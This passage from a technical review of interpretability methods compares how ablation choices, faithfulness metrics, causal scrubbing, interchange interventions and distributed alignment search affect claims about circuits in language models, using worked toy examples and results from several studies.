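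A repair test starts from a corrupted input, such as a sentence with three unrelated names, and inserts the circuit's activations from the normal sentence. Their information can then spread through the rest of the model. Ablating the rest of the model during a normal run is a stricter test because the information can flow only through the circuit.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. Two of the studies used different settings to find their circuits than to test them. The table gives the test settings.

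| Subject of the study | Units | Component type | Values | Token positions | Direction and set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias (2020) | Heads, neurons | Nodes | From the normal input | All | Repair the circuit |
| Factual associations (2022) | Layers | Nodes | From the normal input | Specified | Repair the circuit |
| Indirect objects (2022) | Heads | Nodes | Mean | Specified | Ablate the rest |
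| Automated circuit discovery (2023) | Heads, MLP layers | Edges | From a corrupted input | All | Ablate the rest |
| Python docstrings (2023) | Heads | Nodes | From the normal input | All | Repair the circuit |
| Comparing years (2023) | Heads, MLP layers | Paths | From a corrupted input | All | Ablate the rest |
| Athletes' sports (2023) | Heads, MLP layers | Paths | From a corrupted input | Specified | Ablate the rest |

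### How the choices change the score

Miller and colleagues then varied the method for the indirect-object circuit and measured the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovered.

| Change to the method | Effect on the share recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Lower, with a clear statistical difference for nodes but not for edges |
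| Treat all token positions alike instead of distinguishing them | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Use sentences that name the giver first | Higher |
| Divide for each prompt before averaging | Substantially higher |

A higher share is not always better. A share above 100% means that the ablated model prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, perhaps because the ablation removed parts that work against that name. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so ablating edges at specific positions matches their explanation best. This method gave a median share well over 100%. Had they tested the circuit this way, they might have trusted it less or included different edges.

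*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that most studies still keep all the outgoing connections of the components they select. The components can then use connections that aren't part of the explanation, which can make a circuit look better than it is.

Results for the other two circuits that Miller and colleagues examined also depended on the ablation method. The docstring circuit completes the documentation of a Python function in a small attention-only model. Under edge ablation, it did much better when the ablated edges' values were replaced with means than with resampled values. Distinguishing token positions also had a large effect, and the low scores suggest that the circuit performs important computations at positions its description leaves out.

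The athletes circuit comes from a 2.8-billion-parameter model that recalls whether someone plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the entire model left accuracy at about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. Resampling takes its values from a prompt about a player of a different sport, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. With resampling, accuracy was 0% for both the circuit and the entirely ablated model. The original study aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to describe a full circuit, so this result does not refute it.

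*Circuit Condensation* (2026) shows the opposite pattern to the earlier docstring result. It evaluates its circuits with activations from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, two of its docstring circuits, in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, scored 0.00. A circuit for the same task in another 1-billion-parameter model still scored 0.92. So neither kind of ablation always gives higher scores.

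### Averages that hide single prompts

The order of averaging and dividing matters because dividing first gives heavy weight to prompts on which the full model has only a slight preference.

| Prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, which here gives 2.25/2.25, or 100%, even though the circuit differs from the model by 1 on both prompts. Dividing first and then averaging the two percentages gives 187.5%. That result is far enough from 100% to show the mismatch, but it depends mostly on the second prompt. If the full model's logit difference on that prompt were 0.01, the circuit would recover 15,000% there.

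Miller and colleagues found such outliers when they tested the indirect-object circuit, where a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so it is a weaker explanation of any one answer than the 87% suggests. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average. Averaging the absolute differences, which gives 1 in the example, would also stop errors in opposite directions from cancelling.

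### An edge that carries only positions

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary trained model, so when two ablation methods disagree, researchers can't tell which is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore used compiled transformers. A tool called Tracr converts a short program into transformer weights without training, so the algorithm is known exactly.

One of these models calculates the proportion of characters so far that are x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. An attention head in its second layer receives an edge directly from the input, but uses only the position of each token from this edge.

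Position information is the same for every input of a given length. Resampling an edge that carries this information therefore replaces it with an identical copy, so the output does not change and the edge seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information and the model fails, so the same edge seems essential.

An earlier study had counted this edge as part of the true circuit and found that three automatic circuit discovery methods made mistakes. But all three methods used resampling or an approximation of it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to score edges instead of nodes, and defined the correct circuit as the edges that matter under resampling. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly for this model and for a second model, which reverses a sequence.

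### Whether any circuit can be made to pass

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For the indirect-object task, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if the circuit only has to choose the right name once the model is going to output one.

A researcher could try several ablations and then describe the task to suit whichever gives the best score. In the extreme case, the researcher could replace every activation outside the circuit with its value on the same prompt. This would change nothing, so every circuit, even an empty one, would recover 100% of the logit difference. Taking replacement values from other prompts with the same answer could cause a milder version of this problem.

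Several checks limit this freedom. The normalised formula for faithfulness compares the circuit with the entirely ablated model, so it exposes replacement values that supply the answer themselves. If the entirely ablated model scores as well as the full model, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. The explanation also determines some of the choices. Miller and colleagues say that researchers should ablate edges to test a circuit described by edges, and ablate at individual token positions to test one described by token positions. Researchers could remove most of the remaining freedom by choosing the replacement value before they search for the circuit.

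The claim that the two ablations define different tasks is convincing for the compiled model because we can identify the information that zero ablation removes and resampling keeps. Nobody has identified such a difference for the docstring circuit, so its conflicting scores could equally mean that the circuit is wrong or that one ablation disrupts the model.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) partly defends mean ablation by arguing that abnormal activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so a circuit is unlikely to pass the test by accident. As a further check, the study confirms that ablating the circuit itself destroys performance. But its circuits did much worse in early trials of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that also checks what each component represents.

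Researchers can also test an explanation without ablation by checking its predictions on new prompts. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. This supports the general account of how the model chooses a name, but not the specific list of 26 heads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

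### Statistical tests of circuits

A faithfulness of 87% is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed three strict tests and two more flexible ones in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024).

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts, within 10 percentage points.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
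- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

The strict tests covered two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Durs" with "ley" after an earlier "Dursley". The greater-than circuit completes a phrase like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" so that the second year is later.

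| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and docstring circuits come from toy models. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits come from GPT-2 small, and neither passed a strict test. About 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

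Passing either of the first two tests is weaker evidence than failing it. A pass means only that the test found no difference or dependence in the data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. In the example with two prompts, the circuit scores lower than the model on one and higher on the other, which is the even split the test requires.

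The flexible tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. In the sufficiency test, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit can fail by missing one essential edge, so this result is less impressive than it sounds, but it shows that the published circuits are far from arbitrary.

To test partial necessity, Shi and colleagues compared ablating each circuit with ablating random sets of edges of the same size from outside it. Ablating the circuit had a larger effect for all four circuits. But when they replaced the original values with values from matched prompts, ablating the entire model had less effect than ablating only the indirect-object or greater-than circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its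 quality.

### Benchmarks with known or shared answers

Compiled transformers have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, which makes them poor models of trained networks. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits while keeping more realistic weights. Eighty-five follow compiled programs, and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

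Gupta and colleagues assigned each part of the known algorithm to a component of the new transformer. During training, they replaced the value of one part with its value on a second input, made the same swap in the transformer, and trained it to give the same output as the altered algorithm. An earlier method used only this step, and components outside the intended circuit often ended up affecting the answer. They therefore also swapped the unassigned components and penalised any change in the output. They trained the main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out data.

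Knowing the correct circuits made it possible to rank methods for finding them. On 16 of the models, ACDC, which ablates edges one by one, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients is faster than ACDC. It estimates the effect of swapping each edge from gradients at several points between two inputs, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's.

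Even in these models, the type of ablation affects which components appear to matter. Under mean ablation, only components in the intended circuits affected the output, but under zero ablation, components outside them did too. The training penalises components outside the circuit only when swapping their values changes the answer, so they can still supply a constant that the model needs, like the position information in the compiled example. The models are also very small and perform only one task each. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat them as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large language model.

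*MIB* takes a different approach and fixes the test for everyone. It covers four tasks and four language models, and pairs every prompt with a set counterfactual prompt that supplies the replacement values. It uses the normalised faithfulness formula at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and calculates two scores from the resulting curve:

- The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve. It rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do better than the full model.
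- The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1. It counts any departure from the full model as an error, so lower is better.

A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 therefore raises the first score but counts as an error of 0.3 in the second. Using two scores separates finding the parts that help with a task from reproducing what the model does, two aims that a single percentage had combined.

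On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, circuits found by edge attribution patching without integrated gradients had a distance of 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. The benchmark also ablates with counterfactual values, which should give some advantage to circuits found the same way. The advantage was much smaller in Qwen-2.5, where the distances were 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16 respectively. It disappeared in one model with a known circuit, where the match with the true edges was 0.73 for counterfactual values, 0.78 for means and 0.77 for optimal constants (1 is a perfect match).

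A shared test thus lets researchers compare methods, but its ablation may not be the right one. The test has still helped researchers improve their methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on the benchmark, in which combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

### Circuits that change with the prompt or serve every task

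A circuit can pass tests of sufficiency and necessity without revealing much about a task. It may be an average over prompts that use different components, or consist of components that every task needs. Li and Subramani tested for both problems in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions.

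For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these selections. They did this separately for components, meaning attention heads and whole MLP layers, and for individual MLP neurons. They also used two scoring methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP), which calculates gradients by modified rules. They then ablated the circuits on 200 new prompts per task and calculated three measures:

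- Reuse is the share of a single prompt's selected units that belong to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of a random set of the same size and composition, as a fraction of the original accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the fall in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit, minus the average fall from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

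The table gives the median reuse and the averages of the other measures. The last two columns show the results of repeating the ablations with means instead of zeros.

| Units and scoring method | Reuse | Necessity, zero | Specificity gap, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 0.59 | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 0.14 | 6.9 points |
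| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 0.49 | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 0.45 | 30.7 points |

Component circuits were consistent from prompt to prompt but barely specific to their task. For instance, ablating the circuit for addition might harm answers to science questions about as much as ablating the circuit for science questions. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of the neurons that mattered for one prompt also mattered for most others. Both patterns held under mean ablation, so the arbitrary choice of zero as the replacement value does not explain them.

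The component circuits overlap a lot, which is consistent with the lack of specificity. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of all the components that appeared in either. The circuits that the two scoring methods found for the same task shared only 23%, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers.

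A small specificity gap does not prove that two tasks use the same mechanism. A whole MLP layer can do different work for each task, and ablating it stops all of that work. Accuracy also cannot fall below zero, so if ablating either of two circuits destroys performance, the gap will be near zero even if one ablation does more damage inside the model. Some gaps were also large. Components in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

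Smaller units did not solve the problem. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, which researchers often expect to correspond to single concepts. These circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits, and average reuse rose only from 9.4% to 17.3%. In the indirect-object task, ablating the features shared by most prompts left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani infer that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that pick out the name differ between prompts.

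## Testing claims about what a component represents

Li and Subramani concluded that some features represent the sentence template and others the name. Ablation alone cannot confirm a conclusion like this, because it shows that a component matters but not what its activations represent.

An invented example is a model that decides whether a string of two brackets is balanced. Component A outputs 1 if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Component B outputs 1 if the string starts with an opening bracket. The model answers "balanced" when both outputs are 1.

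| String | A | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| | 1 | 1 | Balanced |
| ) ( | 1 | 0 | Unbalanced |
| ( ( | 0 | 1 | Unbalanced |
| ) ) | 0 | 0 | Unbalanced |

Suppose a researcher claims that A records only whether the brackets balance. Setting A to zero changes the model's answer for "()" to "unbalanced", so A matters, but this would happen whether or not the claim was true. A better test is to swap A's activations between two unbalanced strings, such as ")(" and "((", which should leave the answer unchanged if the claim is right. The researcher runs the model on "((" but gives A its activation from ")(", which is 1. Since B is also 1, the model now outputs "balanced", so the claim is false. If the claim is instead that A records whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, A's activations should be interchangeable only between "()" and ")(" and between "((" and "))", and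 none of these swaps changes an answer.

### The causal scrubbing algorithm

In 2022, researchers at an AI safety organisation turned this kind of swap into a general procedure, described in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. A hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph whose nodes are features such as "equal numbers of brackets", and a list matching each feature to a part of the model. The procedure then replaces as many activations as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run:

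1. Pick a random input as the reference and note its right answer.
2. Start at the model's output and look at the components that feed into it.
3. If the hypothesis matches a component to a feature, pick a random input on which that feature has the same value as on the reference.
4. Compute the component's activation by applying steps 3 to 5 to everything that feeds into it, with the newly picked input as the reference. At the model's input, use the picked input itself.
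5. If the hypothesis gives a component no role, take its activation from a random input.
6. Compare the model's output with the right answer for the original reference, and average over many references.

The score is the share of performance that survives:

share recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss),

where the shuffled loss comes from pairing the model's outputs with the wrong inputs at random.

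In the bracket example, suppose the hypothesis is that A records whether the string is balanced and B has no role. If the reference is "()", A stays at 1, but B comes from a random string and is 1 only half the time, so the model is right half the time. If the reference is unbalanced, A comes from a random unbalanced string and is 1 a third of the time. B is also 1 in half of those cases, so the model wrongly answers "balanced" one time in six. With four equally common strings, accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Shuffling the answers would give 62.5%, so the hypothesis recovers a third of the performance above that baseline. The correct hypothesis, that A records whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal and B records the first bracket, recovers all of it.

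Randomising the components without a role is essential because, if the researcher swapped only A's activation, a component that didn't affect the model's output would pass under any description. When everything else is random, the model can answer correctly only by using the named components.

### Results on brackets and repeated text

Redwood Research applied the algorithm to a small transformer trained to classify bracket strings as balanced or unbalanced. Its researchers had already worked out an explanation by hand, which they divided into three claims:

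- Claim 1: Two attention heads check that the string has equal numbers of each bracket and starts with an opening one. A third checks that no closing bracket comes before its partner.
- Claim 2: The first two heads get their information from the first bracket and from an earlier head that computes the proportion of opening brackets.
- Claim 3: The third head relies on a separate check of the nesting depth at every position.

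| Claims tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

More detailed claims allow more replacements, so small mistakes add up. The full hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. The percentages also make the hypotheses look better than they are, because the baseline is the shuffled model, which is confidently wrong and so performs very poorly. The 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22, while a model that always gave a 26% probability of balance, the true share in the data, would have a loss of 0.57.

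The algorithm was more useful for correcting an explanation of induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. The usual account is that a head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35%. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by revising the account so that the head matches three consecutive tokens instead of one, adding paths through the first layer, and giving a special role to three heads that attend to repeats of the current token.

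One author wrote a few months later that they no longer knew how to interpret such percentages. In a later review, an author still considered the measure the most reasonable one available, but doubted that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of models larger than toy models. Another commenter replied that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well. The algorithm also takes a lot of computation because it treats each path through the model separately, as path ablation does, so Miller and colleagues left it out of their experiments on circuits.

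### How a false hypothesis can pass

Causal scrubbing compares averages, so a false hypothesis can pass if scrubbing makes the model worse on some inputs and better on others. Suppose another model answers "balanced" whenever the first bracket is an opening one. It is wrong about "((" and right about the other three strings. A researcher claims that its answer depends only on whether the string is balanced. Scrubbing then gives each unbalanced string the model's answer to a random unbalanced string.

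| String | Error rate before scrubbing | Error rate after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| | 0 | 0 |
| ) ( | 0 | 1/3 |
| ( ( | 1 | 1/3 |
| ) ) | 0 | 1/3 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance, although the model distinguishes "((" from "))". Comparing the answers string by string would expose the mistake. This kind of cancellation can happen only if the model makes errors, because scrubbing cannot improve on perfect answers.

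Redwood Research describes a related problem with components that suppress a rule of thumb when it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always works, these components only do harm. A hypothesis that omits them makes the model look better, and this gain can hide the loss from omitting something useful. Redwood proposes letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis and checking whether the score changes much.

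Other false hypotheses pass because the data does not distinguish them from true ones. If two features always occur together, they allow the same swaps, so the algorithm gives the same result whichever feature the hypothesis names. Features that usually occur together are nearly as hard to distinguish. In the bracket classifier, a version of claim 1 that left out the check on the first bracket still recovered 88%, compared with 93% for the version that included it.

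### Swaps that predict a new answer

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave the network's answer unchanged, whereas an interchange intervention makes a swap that should change it in a specific way. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher claims that one component stores the sum of the first two. On the input 1, 2, 3, the network outputs 6. The researcher runs it again on this input but replaces the component's activation with the one from the input 4, 5, 6. If the claim is right, the component now holds 9 instead of 3, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 15 would suggest that the component stores the sum of all three numbers.

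Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. If the network ignores a component, swapping it leaves the answer at 6, so the component fails this test even if we don't randomise the rest.

The test is based on causal abstraction, a theory that defines when a simple algorithm is a valid summary of a complicated system. Changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as making the matching change in the network and translating the result back. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, Geiger and colleagues used an early version in 2020 to study how transformers reason about negation and word meanings. They then developed the theory from work by Beckers and Halpern.

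Networks often seem to store information along directions that cut across many neurons, so swapping whole components can be too coarse. A direction is a list of weights v, scaled to length 1, with one weight for each neuron in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives the layer's position along v. If h_A and h_B are the layer's activations on inputs A and B, and p_A and p_B are their positions along v, then patching from A into B gives

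new activation = h_B + (p_A − p_B) v.

This sets the position along v to its value on A and leaves everything at right angles to v as it was on B. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Grant and colleagues used, trains v until the patched network gives the answers the algorithm predicts.

### A direction that works through an inactive pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can change the answer as predicted even if the network does not normally use the patched direction. They call this an interpretability illusion. The patched direction combines a disconnected direction, which differs between the two inputs but does not affect any later layer, with an unrelated dormant direction, which can change the answer but has the same value on both inputs.

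In a small example, a network should answer +1 on input A and −1 on input B. The right answer comes from a route outside the layer under study, which has two neurons. Neuron 1 is +1 on A and −1 on B, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. Neuron 2 is zero on both inputs, but the network adds twice its value to the answer. The researcher patches along the diagonal, which weights the two neurons equally.

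| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Other route | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B with the whole layer from A | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B with only the diagonal from A | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Replacing the whole layer, including the diagonal, leaves B's answer unchanged, but patching only the diagonal changes it to A's. This happens because the patch takes a difference in neuron 1 and writes half of it into neuron 2, which is inactive on both normal inputs. The patch therefore only seems to have located the information that the network uses.

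An MLP layer can have many combinations of neurons that don't affect later computation. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the space of neuron activations have no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in GPT-2 small on the task about Mary and John. In one MLP layer, DAS produced a direction that seemed to encode which name came first, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%.

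They also found a direction in the residual stream that encodes the same information and passed further checks on how the model computes and uses it. They argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than patching inside MLP layers. They also offer an explanation for why small changes to a layer's weights can replace a fact in a language model even if the layer doesn't seem to store it. The edit may activate a dormant direction instead of overwriting the stored fact.

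### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The small example shows why the definition is contestable. Let x be the sum of the two neurons, which is the same diagonal as before, and let y be neuron 1 minus neuron 2. Both x and y are +1 on A and −1 on B, and the layer adds x − y to the answer. Described this way, neither variable is dormant or disconnected. Each records the type of input, and the two cancel in the subtraction. If x and y had been single neurons, "x records the type of input" would have seemed an ordinary, correct explanation.

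Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this equivalent description but doubt that it fits real models. Their results suggest that such a direction exists in nearly every MLP layer between two components that exchange information. They find it implausible that all those layers contain two records that exactly cancel.

The disagreement is partly about what "represents" means. Both descriptions predict the same result for every possible patch, so more patching of this layer cannot decide between them. Under both, swapping the whole layer leaves the answer unchanged. The patch alone is therefore not enough evidence that x explains the network's normal answer, even if x does record the type of input.

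In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) help explain why DAS finds such directions. They prove that when a layer's activation is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction. In the example, patching x moves the answer by +2, patching y moves it by −2, and patching both leaves it unchanged.

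DAS usually trains with a cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as a direction pushes the answer further. In a test on film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a small Qwen model's preference for "terrible" over "great" as the next word. Patching one learned direction just before the output shifted this preference three times as far as replacing the whole review. They then trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, rather than to push the answer as far as possible. Across 14 models, this removed most of the excess just before the output. The result supports Wu and colleagues' point about training, but it means that a large effect from a direction trained the usual way is weak evidence that the network uses that direction.

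Patching the whole layer requires no training, so researchers can report its effect as a reference beside the result for any learned direction. Accuracy alone may not reveal when a learned direction's effect exceeds this reference, because a swap counts as successful whether it barely changes the preferred answer or overshoots by a factor of three.

### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Matching a variable to a direction in a network is restrictive, and the theory of causal abstraction does not require it. But if researchers allow any reversible mapping, the test can become trivial.

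Suppose a layer only copies two input bits, and later layers work out whether they differ. A researcher wrongly claims that the layer already stores the answer, D, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The mapping describes each activation by D and the first bit, which together determine both bits. The researcher swaps in a new value of D, keeps the first bit and converts the result back to an activation. For example, changing D from 0 to 1 turns (0, 0) into (0, 1), and the network correctly answers that the bits differ. Every swap succeeds, so the accuracy is 100%, even though D was computed by the mapping rather than the layer. This is harder to do with a single direction, because no straight line separates the matching pairs from the differing ones.

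Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved a general version in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). Under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm. They also trained flexible mappings on language models with random weights. These models cannot do the task about Mary and John, but the mappings still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. They conclude that the test is informative only when combined with an assumption about how networks encode information.

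Limiting the mapping to directions reduces the problem but does not remove it. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite Sutter and colleagues as saying that even linear mappings sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy, perhaps because the mapping has learned the task. Repeating the search on an untrained network is a useful control. If the mapping scores as well on that network, its success is weak evidence of what the trained network learned.

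### Circuits in networks with few connections

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set loss when they fixed every node outside it at its average activation. A node could be as small as a single neuron or one channel of an attention head. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

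One circuit determines which quotation mark closes a string. An early layer produces two signals. One is active on any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Mean ablation shows that such a circuit is nearly enough for the task, but it does not test the descriptions of the nodes, because it does not replace the circuit's own activations. Causal scrubbing would also require the model's performance to hold when activations with the same described meaning are swapped, and when each node outside the circuit is set to any value it takes on ordinary text.

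The circuits did not fully meet either requirement. To test the first, the researchers limited each node to two values, as if it were on or off. This worked for some tasks but not all. Some nodes carry information in the size of their activation. One node, for example, takes one value for code outside a list, another inside a list and a third inside a nested list.

The second requirement alone was much harder to satisfy than a mean-ablation test. Resampling adds the fluctuations of every omitted node, so a circuit can fail even if each one has only a small effect.

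Besides arguing that abnormal activations rarely help a circuit, the researchers defend the weaker test by comparing it with swapping activations between matched prompts. Swapping gave good scores more easily but left out necessary parts of the circuit. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping between them cannot reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name. Averaging activations over general text removes the name, so the circuit must include that part to pass.

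This is a good reason to prefer mean ablation over matched swaps, but not over causal scrubbing, which can also draw replacements from general text. The researchers themselves write that full confidence will require some variant of causal scrubbing.

They did test one description by using it to predict mistakes. A circuit for closing nested lists appeared to measure depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a longer list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The unablated model made this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability.

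## Compensation and joint effects among components

Ablating a component can leave a model's answer unchanged even if the component helped to produce it, because another component may make up for the loss. Suppose a model has two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is on. If both are on, ablating either one alone leaves the output at 1, but ablating both lowers it to 0. The individual effects add up to 0 even though the joint effect is 1.

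The Shapley value divides the joint effect among the components by averaging each one's contribution over all the orders in which they could be switched on. Whichever of A and B comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

| Measure | A | B | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate only this component | 0 | 0 | The rest of the model cannot do without it |
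| Keep only this component | 1 | 1 | It is enough by itself |
| Ablate it when the other is already off | 1 | 1 | The model needs it once the other has gone |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | It adds to the output on average, over all orders |

None of these scores shows which component supplies the answer on a normal run. In one version of the model, A and B both write 1 and a later step caps the total at 1. In another version, A writes 1 and B writes 1 only if A writes 0. Both versions produce the same table, but in the second, B does nothing until someone ablates A. Researchers can tell the versions apart by measuring each component's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the answer's logit on a normal run. In the second version, the direct effect is 1 for A and 0 for B.

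Shapley values are also hard to compute for real networks. Even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets, so researchers have to estimate the values from a sample of sets. A Shapley value averages a component's effect across these sets and gives each set size the same total weight, so about half of the average comes from models with most of their components turned off. Zhang and colleagues list several Shapley methods for training examples but only one for components, Neuron Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou published in 2020.

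### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found compensation while checking whether their indirect-object circuit had missed any name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over the copying. On normal runs, four of these backup heads behaved much like name movers, while the others copied both names equally or favoured the wrong one. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had led the network to compensate for missing parts.

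In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation even in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the total effect of resample ablation. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

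When McGrath and colleagues ablated a layer, later layers compensated in two ways. After they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers that normally reduce the top answer's logit also reduced it less. For the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

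The compensation was most regular for layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLP layers counteracting less, and hardly any from another attention layer taking over, so the image of new heads growing fits only part of what happened.

### How much of a single head's effect returns

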